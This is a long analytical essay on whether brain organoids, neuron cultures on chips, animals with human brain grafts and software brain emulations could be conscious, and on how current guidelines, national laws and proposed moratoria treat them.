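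Searle considered the objection to his Chinese room argument that a program might understand Chinese if it simulated every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. He replied by imagining the man in the room operating a system of water pipes, opening and closing valves that stood for synapses in the right order. The man still wouldn't understand Chinese, and Searle thought it absurd to say that the pipes would. His critics answered that the understanding might belong to the whole system rather than the man, just as no single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese.

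In Searle's view, the pipes copy the brain's pattern of firing but not its power to cause consciousness, just as a model of digestion can't digest a pizza. He allowed that an artefact with the same causal powers as the brain could have a mind, even if it wasn't made of carbon compounds. But he never specified what those powers were, so his view rules out conscious software much more clearly than conscious chips.

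### Simulated metabolism and bodies

Someone building an emulation could try to answer the biological objections by also modelling each cell's energy supply, the chemicals that damage it, and a body with a heartbeat and a gut. Whether this would help depends on which biological claim one accepts.

Theories that require living cells would not flag a brain emulation, because a simulated cell isn't alive. Seth's point that simulated rain makes nothing wet also applies to simulated metabolism. If the virtual body starves, some numbers fall to zero and the computer keeps running, so nothing real is struggling to survive.

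Solms doesn't require living cells, so he could reach the opposite verdict about an emulation with a working brainstem and a body that could run short of energy. He might reasonably ask that running out of energy actually end the system's activity, which a programmer could arrange. Eon's fly falls far short of this because it has a detailed outer body but no internal needs. Taste signals steer it toward food whether or not it has just eaten.

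A robot that had to find its own power and repair its own circuits to keep working would be a harder case for Seth, because it would depend on its own actions outside any simulation. Seth allows that life need not be carbon-based, and he thinks the line between simulating a process and physically carrying it out isn't sharp. But the more a machine had to maintain itself in this way, the more it would resemble a new kind of organism rather than an emulation in software.

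### Sandberg's advice and a later response

Nobody knows whether brain emulations have experiences. In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), the researcher Anders Sandberg recommended assuming that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treating it accordingly, which he called the principle of assuming the most. Under this principle, a laboratory should treat a virtual mouse as carefully as a real one, because it is worse to mistreat something that can suffer than to take unnecessary care with a machine.

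Some of this care would be easy to provide, since researchers could give a virtual animal a perfect painkiller, without a drug's side effects, by switching off the relevant part of the model. Sandberg also considered that emulations might one day replace many experiments on real animals, but that scientists will need to scan and kill a lot of animals to get there. He saw further problems with human emulations, including whether a volunteer can meaningfully consent on behalf of a copy and what researchers would owe a damaged copy.

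The principle is sensible because it doesn't require settling which theory is right, but it is less clear which models it covers. Sandberg had in mind systems that reproduce what a brain does, and a network that shares a fly's wiring diagram but not its moods, needs or learning may not qualify. When the fly demonstrations spread in September 2026, at least one commenter worried that people were torturing a virtual insect. Mineault answered flatly that virtual fly brains are not conscious. His technical points support only the weaker claim that these models are not copies of a fly's mind, but the main theories give his conclusion some support, for different reasons. The models run on ordinary computers, which counts against consciousness under IIT. They also aren't alive and have no bodily needs, and nobody has found a workspace in them.

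Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, start from a case with much stronger evidence. They imagine Emma, an emulation that a company builds in 2080 from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. By then, the science of consciousness strongly suggests that a perfect emulation would have the same experiences as a person. To make Emma useful and safe, the company erases her memories, deceives her about where she is, and makes her feel fear whenever she has an unwanted thought. Because she runs fast, one stage of this lasts about ten million years for her and less than two years for the company.

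Bradley and Saad conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating such systems, and that developers should delay them until they have resolved the ethical problems. This goes further than Sandberg's principle, which is mainly about how to treat an emulation once it exists. Someone who accepts IIT or Seth's view could agree that Emma's treatment would be terrible if she were conscious, but deny that an emulation on an ordinary computer could be conscious. If IIT is right, the argument would still apply to emulations on neuromorphic hardware, but if Seth is right, it might not apply to any emulation.

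Emma's early life is a more immediate worry than her mature one. Her mind barely functions for the equivalent of several million years, then spends about another million in states that resemble dreaming or psychosis before she thinks coherently. These details are invented, but the first attempt to emulate a complicated brain would probably go wrong, and its builders would have to run many broken versions to find out why. Sandberg's principle gives less guidance about those versions, because a broken emulation may feel nothing, or may feel something the original never did.

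## How guidance and law treat these systems

Sandberg's principle for emulations is only advice, but researchers who grow organoids or graft them into animals already answer to committees, funders and sometimes the law. Most of the rules protect cell donors and the animals that receive the grafts. *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research* (Jackson, 2024) points out that if an organoid could have good or bad experiences, the law might for the first time have to consider the interests of human tissue itself.

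### The stem-cell society's guidelines

The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), a professional body, publishes one of the most comprehensive sets of guidelines for this work. The guidelines aren't law, but university committees use them to review projects, funders require or encourage compliance, and journals check that papers follow them, according to *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research*, the report of a 2025 Asilomar conference.

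ISSCR's *Laboratory-based Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research, Embryo Research, and Related Research Activities* (2025) sorts experiments by how much specialised oversight they need. Specialised oversight means review by scientists, ethicists, legal experts and members of the public who have no direct part in the research.

| Category | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | No specialised review, once the usual laboratory committees have assessed the work | Neural organoids in a dish |
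| 1B | A report to the oversight body, which doesn't normally review further | Human stem cells in animal embryos that stay in a dish |
| 2 | Full specialised review before the work starts | Human stem cells in animal embryos that develop in a womb |
| 3A | Not permitted at present | Pregnancy with a gene-edited human embryo |
| 3B | Prohibited | Placing a stem-cell model of an embryo in a womb |

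ISSCR places neural organoids in the most lightly regulated category because it finds "no biological evidence" of consciousness or pain perception that would justify specialised review. It adds that researchers should be aware of ethical issues that may arise as organoids mature for longer or as laboratories join several together. But it doesn't specify how long or how many, or what a researcher who notices such an issue should do. Pașca's four-part assembloid, which includes pain-sensing neurons, therefore seems to fall into the same category as a plain cortical organoid.

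ISSCR (2025) revised only the section on embryo models, so its statement about consciousness dates from 2021. That was before DishBrain, the rats that learned to respond to activity in human neurons, and the mice with a mostly human cortex. None of these shows that an organoid in a dish is conscious, but a rule that rests on an absence of evidence needs regular checking. Participants at the Asilomar meeting counted only three substantial revisions of the guidelines in 18 years.

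The rules for stem-cell models of embryos are much stricter than those for neural organoids. Reviewers must ask why a simpler model wouldn't do, and researchers must propose a time limit tied to the stages of development they want to study. ISSCR considers an open-ended limit "never appropriate" for these models, whereas a laboratory can keep a neural organoid alive for five years without setting a limit. Lewis and Holm (2026), in *Human stem cell-based embryo models and the 2025 ISSCR Guidelines*, argue that the boundary between embryo models and three-dimensional tissues that model a single stage or structure remains ambiguous. How a project is classified greatly affects how much review it gets.

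Grafts into the brains of animals after birth are also exempt from specialised review, but ISSCR adds conditions. The institution's animal research committee must review the work with help from someone who knows stem-cell or developmental biology. Researchers should collect baseline data on ordinary animals, run small pilot studies, and record any departure from what is normal for the species. The committee must be able to change the experiment or withdraw animals from it. ISSCR bases these conditions on experience with genetically altered animals, which has shown that genetic changes can produce new defects.

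The timing of a graft can affect the level of review more than the amount of human tissue does. The Stanford team gave its mice human organoids a few days after birth, so the work fell outside Category 2. Putting human stem cells into an embryo that then develops in a womb would require full review, and the researchers would have to pause at set points to check how far the cells had spread. Yet a mouse that received its graft after birth could end up with far more human brain tissue than one given human cells as an embryo. ISSCR's guidance on embryos also discusses removing an organ from the host so that donor cells can replace it, which resembles what the Stanford team did to the cortex.

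It is unclear whether the Category 2 rule would apply to putting an organoid into a fetus. The rule covers stem cells and derivatives "with broad potential", but many cells in a cortical organoid have already committed to becoming cortex.

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published a report on neural organoids and grafts in 2021. Its committee thought organoids were extremely unlikely to be aware or feel pain in the foreseeable future, but wanted scientists to revisit the question as organoids became more complex. The report doesn't sort experiments into review categories. Participants at the Asilomar meeting considered it thorough but noted that the Academies write such reports only when somebody commissions and pays for them, so they may never write another on organoids.

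### What national laws cover

In May 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, which advises on ethical questions in biology and medicine in the UK, published *Neural organoids*, a survey of the rules there and in three other countries. *Neural organoids* describes a gap in UK law that leaves organoids outside two statutes. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 governs research on embryos, but it stops applying once scientists have taken an embryo apart and made a line of stem cells from it. The Human Tissue Act 2004 covers cells that come directly from a human body but excludes material created outside the body.

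Parliament passed the 2004 Act after scandals in which hospitals had kept organs without proper consent, and had no reason then to consider organoids. The UK Stem Cell Bank, which isn't a statutory regulator, has a committee that approves projects using embryonic stem cells, but the committee doesn't cover stem cells made from adult skin or blood. Two nearly identical organoids can therefore get different amounts of review because of where their cells came from. That difference makes sense for protecting donors and respecting embryos, but the cells' origin is irrelevant to whether either organoid could suffer.

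A grafted mouse has much more protection. Under the Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986, the institution, the researcher and the project each need a licence, and a local ethics body must review the project first. The Act covers all living vertebrates other than humans, as well as cephalopods such as octopuses.

The UK's Academy of Medical Sciences also calls for expert scrutiny of experiments that might make an animal's brain work in a more "human-like" way. The government endorsed this guidance in 2016, but the Academy wrote it in 2011, before the first paper on neural organoids, and didn't define "human-like". The phrase may also lead reviewers to focus on the wrong changes. The xenocortical mice avoided open spaces more than other mice did, and if that reflects anxiety, it matters for their welfare whether or not it is human-like.

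German law bans creating embryos for research and requires a licence to use imported embryonic stem-cell lines, which must date from before May 2007. These restrictions don't apply to reprogrammed adult cells or what scientists grow from them. The Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, considers the rules for organoids in a dish adequate, but recommends monitoring the field and having specialists review grafts into animals' brains.

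In the United States, federal rules determine which embryonic stem-cell lines researchers can use with public money. Organoids grown from reprogrammed adult cells are largely unregulated federally, and privately funded laboratories face fewer restrictions than publicly funded ones. Animal research committees often judge grafts into animals case by case.

China has gone furthest in addressing possible consciousness in its rules. In April 2025 its national science ethics committee issued guidelines for research on human organoids, which Nuffield's working group believes were the first anywhere to focus on organoids. They call for specialised review committees and limits on mixing human and animal cells. Under the guidelines, researchers should also look for signs of emerging consciousness with several methods, including recordings of electrical activity.

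According to the commentary on which the working group relied, the guidelines contain no numerical thresholds. This is understandable, since nobody has calibrated a test of consciousness for organoids, but two committees could therefore follow the guidelines and still reach opposite decisions about the same recording. The requirement is still useful because it produces a record that later researchers can reinterpret.

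### Nuffield's verdict and its proposed framework

Jackson chaired the council's working group, which included lawyers, ethicists and scientists, among them Madeline Lancaster, who led the 2013 study that introduced neural organoids. The group defined sentience as the capacity to experience feelings such as pain, pleasure, sadness or joy. It concluded that organoids and similar models, including assembloids and biocomputing systems, currently lack the biological complexity that might indicate sentience. It therefore considered new legislation premature and disproportionate, but said the government should keep the question under review.

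The verdict is reasonable for the systems that exist now. The working group's other argument, that organoids are models of the brain and "not actual brains", is weaker. A system wouldn't need to be a whole brain to feel something, since a person can be conscious with one hemisphere. "Biological complexity" is also a vague standard, because extra cortical neurons would add complexity without making an organoid a better candidate for consciousness under Merker's or Solms's theories.

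The working group wants a framework for recognising when an organoid might be becoming a sentience candidate. It suggests three kinds of evidence as a starting point:

- the tissue itself, such as complexity comparable to that of a human or a protected animal;
- what researchers connect it to, such as a computer that lets it interact with an environment, or an animal's brain at a sensitive stage of development;
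- the purpose of the research, such as reproducing responses to pain or enhancing an animal's cognition.

Meeting one of these criteria would prompt a closer ethical review but wouldn't by itself stop an experiment. On a plain reading, the list would cover DishBrain, the rats that received grafts as newborns, and the assembloid with pain-sensing neurons. This seems about right for a test that only triggers a review, since missing a serious case would be worse than holding an unnecessary review. However, the list doesn't include a brainstem, which Birch treats as decisive. The group suggests that the review could be mandatory, but without a new law, only employers, funders or journals could enforce it.

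The working group takes its precedent from animal welfare. In 2021 Birch and colleagues assessed the evidence of sentience in crabs, octopuses and their relatives against eight criteria, some about nervous systems and others about behaviour. Their review influenced the decision to recognise these animals in UK law. A framework for organoids would have less evidence to draw on, because most organoids can't behave at all, and a culture in a closed loop behaves only in ways its designers have made possible.

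Others have proposed simpler rules. Birch and Browning suggested bringing organoids under animal research laws, which would make committees weigh possible suffering against benefits. The ethicists Julian Koplin and Julian Savulescu proposed regulating organoids by the age of the fetus they resemble. This rule would be easy to apply, but an organoid can match a fetus in gene activity and still lack a thalamus, a brainstem and a body. Basing the rule on which parts are present and working would make more sense.

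Nobody knows how much of this research is taking place. UK researchers don't have to register basic research with their institutions, so the working group recommends that universities and companies log every organoid project and update the entry when plans change. The group would also like a national register, but there is no obvious existing body to run one, and nobody could force laboratories to contribute. The other safeguards depend on logging, because a committee can't review a worrying change in an experiment it doesn't know about.

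On 29 October 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics announced that it would lead a group of organisations in writing UK guidance, as the working group had recommended. Its announcement, *New UK Stakeholder Alliance on neural organoid research formed*, lists members including the Human Tissue Authority, the Health Research Authority and the unit that licenses animal research. The alliance plans to cover donor consent, animal welfare and organoids combined with animals or computers, and to develop a shared understanding of what sentience means in this field. It has not yet published any guidance.

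### Calls for a ban and for milder precautions

Jackson reports that some American neuroscientists went much further at the Society for Neuroscience's 2019 meeting. They suggested that organoids might already have some form of consciousness, and called for a complete moratorium on organoid research until laboratories could screen for it effectively. No one has a validated screening method yet, so such a moratorium would still be in force and would have stopped nearly all organoid research since then.

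Henry Greely, a legal scholar at Stanford, considers organoid pain unlikely because organoids are too small and simple. In *Human neural organoid research needs better regulation* (The Scientist), he puts donors' consent and the welfare of grafted animals first. That order is sensible because we already know that donors and mice have interests. But size is a poor guide to sentience, as the honeybee comparison shows, and Greely's case would be stronger if he pointed to the parts that organoids lack.

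A panel covered in The Scientist's *As Neural Organoid Research Accelerates, Scientists Discuss Ethics* agreed unanimously that organoids are not conscious. This is less informative than it sounds because the panel relied on definitions of consciousness that involve forming and keeping memories, and a system that remembers nothing could still have a bare sensation of grey.

Jackson considers how far precaution should go. She cites the philosopher Tomasz Żuradzki, who describes two possible mistakes: permitting research that harms something with moral status, and forbidding research on something that has none. Supporters of a strict precautionary rule assume that the first mistake is worse. They need to justify that assumption, because a mistaken ban could harm people with Alzheimer's disease by delaying a treatment.

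Jackson herself suggests a milder precaution, which aims to reduce possible suffering rather than eliminate it. Laboratories could apply the principles they already use for animals. They would use tissue known to be non-sentient whenever it would answer the research question, check that the likely benefits justify any possible harm, and look for ways to lower the risk. She also argues that laboratories should not be allowed to treat tissue as non-sentient just because nobody understands it, since that would give them a reason not to find out more.

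### The Asilomar meeting

In November 2025, Pașca and a group of neuroscientists, ethicists and lawyers published an article in *Science* calling for "a continuing international process to watch, and to guide" organoid research. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, they argued that no national body sees the whole field, because laboratories in different countries often work together, and that committees need guidance that can change as quickly as the science does. They also wanted the public to have a say in where the research goes. Many of their concerns apply to Pașca's own laboratory, which built several of the most advanced assembloids and grafts.

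The same month, scientists, ethicists, patient advocates, journalists and others met at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the safety of genetic engineering in 1975. Dehaene, Farahany and Kaganovsky were among those who attended. Brie Linkenhoker, who designed the meeting, wrote the report that appeared in September 2026.

On the evidence presented there, current organoids in a dish seemed unlikely to be sentient, because they lack senses, muscles, an internal environment to regulate, and connections between thalamus and cortex. These are better reasons than size because they identify what would have to change, and assembloids already have crude versions of some of these features. Anyone who finds these reasons convincing should reassess the question each time a feature is added, rather than waiting until a whole brain can be grown.

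The Asilomar Conference report lists several proposals for monitoring:

- comparing organoids' complexity with that of simple animals that show evidence of sentience;
- tracking particular signs, such as sustained rhythms, responses to stimuli, or activity that represents an internal state;
- developing clearer theories of which kinds of neural organisation matter morally;
- deciding which combinations of size, complexity and function should make ethical review mandatory.

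Some signs are much stronger evidence of consciousness than others. Cortical organoids already produce rhythms, but these don't show that organoids have experiences. Evidence that one part of an organoid used another part's activity as a representation would be much more telling. Triggers that combine several features are also better than a single limit on the number of neurons, because a laboratory could exceed that limit without adding any new ability.

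Participants agreed that the field needs continuous monitoring, better communication with the public, and guidance broad enough to anticipate ethical problems. They mostly preferred guidance to binding regulation. They didn't decide whether to create a new body or use existing ones, or who should pay. Patient advocates said they didn't want research to slow down, but wanted confidence that it was proceeding responsibly.

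Participants at the meeting set no threshold for possible sentience. The report leaves that to academic work that would run alongside the writing of guidelines over the next two or three years. It recommends that the first guidelines cover animal welfare, donor consent, misuse, communication and the move to clinical treatments. The list omits the welfare of the organoids themselves. It would be hard to turn disputed theories of consciousness into a checklist within a few months. But if the academic work takes longer than expected, laboratories could have detailed rules on these topics but none on possible sentience, the question that first alarmed many people.

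The report is wrong that ISSCR requires researchers to report work on organoids in a dish. ISSCR requires reports for Category 1B and places these organoids in Category 1A, so present oversight is even lighter than the meeting's participants may have believed.

### Donor consent for biocomputing

People whose cells are used in a biocomputer may never have heard of biocomputing. Biobanks usually ask donors for general consent to a range of future research, and cell lines can last indefinitely. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics points out that biocomputing would have been hard to foresee even a few years ago. DishBrain is an extreme example because some of its human neurons came from the cells of newborn babies, who could not consent.

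Some donors might object on religious grounds, or dislike the idea of a company using human neural tissue. In a US study, some participants saw an organoid as an extension of the donor. There is no reason to think an organoid carries a donor's memories or identity, but people are still entitled to decide what happens to their cells. Participants at Asilomar discussed whether biocomputing might be a special case and couldn't agree on what kind of consent it should require.

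ISSCR already recommends telling donors about possible commercial uses, and Nuffield's working group wants consent forms to mention neural organoids where that use is realistic. Under China's guidelines, researchers should let donors opt in again when the work takes an unexpected direction. That would respect donors' wishes more fully, but it is expensive, and some donors don't want to be contacted again. It also does little for existing cell lines, because laboratories often have no record of who the donor was, and donors may be unable to withdraw cells that have already become a line. A separate box for biocomputing on the consent form would be an inexpensive improvement for new donations.

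Donors' consent can't settle whether the tissue might suffer. A person can agree to donate skin cells, but has no obvious right to consent on behalf of a sentient being that someone later grows from them.

### Four cases under the present rules

The table applies these rules to four systems. The entries describe the usual position, and a particular university or funder may ask for more.

| System | Who reviews it | On what ground | Does possible consciousness count? |
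|---|---|---|---|
| Cortical organoid in a university laboratory | The usual laboratory committees, without specialised review | Source of the cells and donor consent | Only as ISSCR's reason for the exemption |
| Mouse with a human graft | An animal research committee with added expertise, plus government licensing in the UK | Harm to the animal, weighed against the benefits | Yes for a mouse's ordinary capacity to suffer, but seldom for changes in that capacity |
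| Rented culture of human neurons used by a company | Possibly nobody, after checks on the source of the cells | Donor consent | No |
| Emulation of a mouse's brain | Nobody, once the model exists | Harm to the living mice used to build it | No |

The light review of the cortical organoid fits the evidence fairly well, since the tissue has no known way to suffer. The weakness is that the same rules still apply if the laboratory later adds other brain regions. In China, the researchers would also be expected to look for signs of consciousness.

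The grafted mouse gets the most protection, which is appropriate because mice can suffer with or without human cells. But animal committees usually judge a procedure by what they know about the species. Participants at Asilomar pointed out that this may not be enough if a graft changes what the animal can feel. ISSCR's baseline measurements and pilot studies could reveal a change in behaviour, but someone would still have to interpret it.

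A company that rents a culture faces the least scrutiny of anyone working with living tissue. FinalSpark charges about $1,000 a month for remote access to its cultures and doesn't require customers to disclose their plans. Cortical Labs sells a CL1 for about $35,000. ISSCR's guidelines exempt ordinary cell culture from specialised review, and connecting the cells to a computer doesn't change their category. A university scientist might still have to meet a journal's requirements to publish the results, but a company that used its own money and published nothing could avoid that check too.

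Present cultures are poor candidates for sentience, so the immediate risk is small. The arrangement is still bad, because a customer could switch from a harmless task to trying to create something like pain without anyone else finding out. The simplest remedy would be for providers to ask customers about their purpose, keep a record, and refuse or refer the few requests that meet criteria like Nuffield's. Providers may prefer to write such rules themselves, and companies already help shape guidance. A Cortical Labs employee co-wrote the Asia Pacific Neuroethics Working Group's 2026 recommendations. Company employees know the technology well, but their employers have a financial interest in how strict the rules are.

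None of the rules in Nuffield's survey of four countries, or in ISSCR's guidelines, covers brain emulations. ISSCR's rules apply to cells, embryos and animals, human tissue laws apply only to tissue, and the UK's animal research law protects only living animals. The UK alliance will consider computers, but only when they are combined with organoids or related models.

The law does apply while researchers are building the emulation. They would have to record from living mice and kill at least one to map its brain, and a committee would weigh that harm against the benefits. Once the model was running, they could simulate an injury or a state of fear as often as they liked without approval. Someone who shares Seth's view would think the law stops in the right place, because nothing in the computer is alive, but a workspace theorist who expected a faithful copy to feel what the mouse felt would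 think it stops too early. Nuffield's working group also wants the government to prepare more flexible laws for new biotechnologies, but its proposal would not cover a running emulation.

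## Would these cases give a moratorium an agreed core?

Most existing rules determine who reviews an experiment, and reviewers can usually approve it with changes. A moratorium would forbid a whole kind of research in advance. Its supporters therefore need a stronger justification than a review committee does, and they need to define clearly what they want to forbid.

### Metzinger's ban until 2050

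Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, proposes a global ban until 2050 on research that "directly aims at or knowingly risks" artificial consciousness "on post-biotic carrier systems". He starts from the principle that nobody should risk adding to the suffering in the universe without very good reasons. Evolution has already produced suffering in enormous numbers of animals. Conscious machines might one day outnumber people and so could cause a second "explosion" of suffering, which might be irreversible. Nobody can estimate how likely this is, since we have no accepted theory of consciousness and no good theory of suffering that applies regardless of hardware. Metzinger considers it unethical to take a potentially huge risk that nobody can calculate.

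Metzinger openly gives suffering priority over happiness in his argument, and he doesn't weigh the good experiences conscious machines might have against the bad ones. Someone who gave both equal weight would want to know which were more likely before supporting a ban.

Metzinger wants scientists to study suffering during the ban, which could end early or continue past 2050 depending on what they learn. He admits that this research might produce the first artificial suffering. In Sentience Institute's *Thomas Metzinger on a moratorium on artificial sentience development* (2022), he says at least four groups have more or less told him they will create artificial consciousness if they can. He doesn't expect them to succeed soon, but points out that the scientists who discovered nuclear fission didn't expect to succeed soon either.

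He also lists four conditions that any system must meet to suffer:

- It must be conscious.
- It must have a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences a state as its own.
- Some of its states must be negative, meaning that it wants them to end.
- Its self-model must be "transparent". The system can't experience the model as a model, much as we look through a clean window without noticing the glass, so it can't distance itself from a bad state.

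Blocking any one of these conditions would prevent suffering, so engineers might be able to design a conscious system that couldn't suffer. Current organoids and chip cultures don't appear to meet the second condition, because nobody has found anything in them that represents the tissue to itself. A faithful emulation of a human brain would copy the person's self-model and dislikes, so if it were conscious, it would presumably meet the other three conditions. Metzinger's reasons therefore apply much better to future emulations than to current tissue.

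### Which systems the ban would cover

Metzinger's 2021 paper mentions neither organoids nor brain emulations. It defines "synthetic phenomenology", his name for the field he wants to ban, as the modelling and design of conscious systems "on artificial hardware". An emulation on a computer fits that definition, but living neurons don't. Elsewhere, however, he lists "biological, artificial, or post-biotic" systems as if they were distinct, which allows for a post-biotic system that isn't a machine.

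Metzinger fills that gap in a later commentary in *Applied ethics* (2025), where he writes that work on organoid intelligence could unexpectedly produce conscious states. He counts organoid tissue as post-biotic because it is neither wholly a human-made artefact nor the product of ordinary reproduction. Human neurons on a chip also fit that description. The commentary doesn't mention emulations or repeat the call for a ban, so we can't be sure that Metzinger wants to ban organoid research. But if the 2021 ban uses "post-biotic" in the 2025 sense, it covers organoids, chip cultures and emulations.

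Animals with grafted human tissue are a less clear case. The tissue comes from a laboratory, but it grows in a mouse that was born normally and would probably have been conscious without the graft.

Even for the systems it covers, the ban applies only to research that aims to create consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. A project to build a conscious emulation would have to stop now, however crude its present models were. Someone using the fly model to study feeding circuits could continue. Most organoid research aims to understand disease, so the ban would cover it only if it "knowingly risks" creating consciousness. A researcher persuaded by Wood and colleagues might have to stop, while another who grows the same tissue but agrees with Croxford and Bayne could continue. A workable law couldn't depend on what each scientist believes, so a regulator would have to decide how much risk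 counts.

### Krzanowski's objection

In *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology*, Krzanowski (2024) argues that Metzinger's case rests on a category mistake, like saying that the number two is blue. As he reads it, Metzinger assumes that any conscious system would have everything that human consciousness has, including suffering, and carries this assumption over from real animals to imaginary conscious machines. Krzanowski thinks philosophers may speculate like this but shouldn't base a worldwide ban on it.

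The best reply is that Metzinger doesn't assume this. He writes that we can easily conceive of self-conscious beings that don't suffer, and the four conditions would be pointless if consciousness guaranteed suffering. In the 2025 commentary he says again that not all conscious systems can suffer. His argument requires only that some artificial systems might suffer.

We can also reason sensibly about things that don't exist yet. An engineer who predicts that an unbuilt bridge would collapse is applying what we know about existing bridges. The prediction may be wrong, but it makes sense, unlike talk of a blue number. Whether a machine could be conscious is disputed, and calling the idea a category mistake assumes that it couldn't be.

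Krzanowski defines artefacts as non-biological, so his objection hardly applies to organoids, which exist and consist of the same kinds of cells as a brain. His stronger points are that researchers in many areas of AI can't calculate the risks, and that ignorance can be a reason for careful study. If every incalculable risk justified a ban, IIT's supporters would have to support banning almost everything that contains a dense network. Metzinger needs a way to separate a serious possibility from one we merely can't exclude.

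### Birch's brainstem rule

In *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?*, Birch (2024) tries to supply that distinction with the idea of a sentience candidate. A candidate must have a realistic possibility of sentience, and the evidence must be rich enough for people to identify risks to its welfare and design precautions. A kidney organoid fails this test, although on IIT it may have a trace of consciousness. Birch considers the full version of IIT fair to discuss in a seminar but too speculative to guide policy.

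Under Birch's brainstem rule, a neural organoid of any size is a sentience candidate if it develops a working brainstem, including the midbrain, or grows connections into one. The brainstem must regulate arousal and produce sleep-wake cycles, though an artificial device that did the same job would also count. Birch doesn't claim that such an organoid would definitely be sentient, or that no other kind of organoid could be a candidate.

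The rule starts from existing medical practice, which lets surgeons remove organs from a registered donor whose brainstem has permanently stopped working. Such a person is no longer sentient on any view that Birch considers credible. Theorists who disagree about what the brainstem contributes to experience can therefore all accept that an organoid without anything like a brainstem is a poor candidate for sentience.

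This agreement doesn't by itself support the rule, because it shows that a human brain needs a brainstem to be sentient, while the rule treats a working brainstem as enough to make an organoid a candidate. Birch bases that step on the theories of Merker, Panksepp and Solms, which imply that such an organoid would probably be sentient. He asks other theorists to accept only that these theories are credible enough to take seriously. This differs from an agreed core, in which every theory has to flag the system itself.

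Birch expects some people to object that an organoid isn't a living organism. He replies that if someone removed an animal's body and left its brain and brainstem working, we couldn't be confident that sentience had gone. An organoid with a working brainstem would be a similar system, but one that researchers had built. However, the isolated brain would once have had a body, and Croxford and Bayne think this history is essential. Anyone who shares their view can accept Birch's conclusion about the isolated brain and still reject it for the organoid.

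Birch suggests two ways governments could respond if an organoid becomes a sentience candidate. They could ban that type of organoid, either for a fixed time or indefinitely, while allowing research on simpler ones. He compares this to the UK's 14-day limit on growing human embryos, under which society gives up some knowledge to avoid even a small risk. Or they could require a licence and a review of harms and benefits for each project, as the UK does for animal research. A laboratory would then have to explain why it couldn't use tissue without a brainstem. Birch doesn't choose between these responses and thinks different organoids may call for different ones.

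Reviewers should allow for the possibility that tissue without a body can be harmed. People who have lost a limb can still feel pain in it, so pain circuits can be active without the usual signals from the body. If an organoid developed such circuits, they might become active unpredictably.

Today the rule would stop no research on tissue in a dish. The organoid that Kshirsagar and colleagues joined to midbrain and hindbrain tissue comes closest, but they didn't show that this tissue regulates arousal or produces sleep–wake cycles. A graft in a mouse could meet the rule's wording if its fibres connected to the mouse's brainstem. But Birch's main concern is tissue outside an animal, and he already regards animals with grafts as sentient because the host animals are. The rule covers only neural organoids, so it doesn't apply to emulations.

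### Limits based on fetal development

Koplin and Savulescu (2020), in *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research*, are concerned because organoids partly repeat the development of a human brain. If a fetus becomes conscious at a certain stage, an organoid that reaches the same stage might deserve protection too. Medical Xpress (2018) describes a limit that would restrict research on organoids resembling the brain of a fetus older than 20 weeks, the earliest estimate of when human consciousness begins.

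Research can continue under restrictions. According to Discover's *Artificial Brains May Pose a Startling Ethical Dilemma*, Koplin and Savulescu would have laboratories make only as many organoids as they need, and make them no more complex than the research requires. The expected benefits would also have to justify any possible harm. BioEdge reports that they want researchers to screen organoids for unexpected mental abilities and, when in doubt, to overestimate their moral status.

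A 20-week limit would affect a lot of current work. Some organoids resemble the brain of a 19-to-24-week fetus after less than three months in a dish, and the grafts in the xenocortical mice had roughly reached the end of the second trimester. But the Johns Hopkins organoid, which has midbrain and hindbrain tissue, resembled an embryo's brain at four to six weeks. The limit would therefore restrict ordinary cortical tissue with no known way to suffer, but not the Johns Hopkins organoid, which comes closest to triggering Birch's rule. It also couldn't apply to a flat culture that plays Pong or to an emulated fly, because neither resembles a fetal brain of any age.

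The article that Farahany and Seth cite puts the earliest plausible start of consciousness near the end of the second trimester, some weeks later than the estimate behind the 20-week limit. The choice of week also matters, because many organoids would fall between the two.

### The verdicts of the theories

The table gives each theory's verdict on the main cases. "A successor might" means that the present system fails but a foreseeable version could pass. Because IIT allows a trace of experience in almost any matter, its verdicts are about whether a system has more than a trace. The views that require living cells or self-regulation give only necessary conditions for consciousness, so the highest possible verdict in their columns, even for a rat, is "cannot be ruled out".

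| System | Workspace theory | IIT | Living-cells view | Self-regulation view | Brainstem view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortical organoid in a dish | A successor might | Cannot be ruled out | Cannot be ruled out | A successor might | A successor might |
| Assembloid with pain-sensing neurons | A successor might | Cannot be ruled out | Cannot be ruled out | A successor might | A successor might |
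| Neurons on a chip that play a game | A successor might | Cannot be ruled out | Cannot be ruled out | A successor might | A successor might |
| Rat with a human graft | Cannot be ruled out | Cannot be ruled out | Cannot be ruled out | Cannot be ruled out | Meets conditions |
| Mouse with a mostly human cortex | Cannot be ruled out | Cannot be ruled out | Cannot be ruled out | Cannot be ruled out | Meets conditions |
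| Fly model on an ordinary computer | A successor might | No | No | No | A successor might |
| Faithful human emulation on an ordinary computer (not built) | Meets conditions | No | No | No | Cannot be ruled out |
| The same emulation on suitable neuromorphic chips (not built) | Meets conditions | Cannot be ruled out | No | No | Cannot be ruled out |
| Assembloid with several cortical regions, a thalamus, a working brainstem and something to regulate (not built) | Cannot be ruled out | Cannot be ruled out | Cannot be ruled out | Cannot be ruled out | Cannot be ruled out |

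The last column's verdicts on emulations follow Solms, who doesn't require living cells, and assume that the emulation includes a brainstem and bodily needs.

If the core is limited to systems rated at least "cannot be ruled out" under every family of theories, the only existing systems in it are the two grafted animals, with no organoids, chip cultures or emulations. The animals qualify because they are rodents, and would do so without the human cells. A moratorium on this basis would therefore have to cover ordinary animal experiments too, unless there were some other reason to single out human tissue.

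If "a successor might" counted as a flag, a moratorium would cover all the living tissue in the table, including a plain cortical organoid grown to study a virus. That would come close to banning the whole field, mostly because of what other laboratories might build later.

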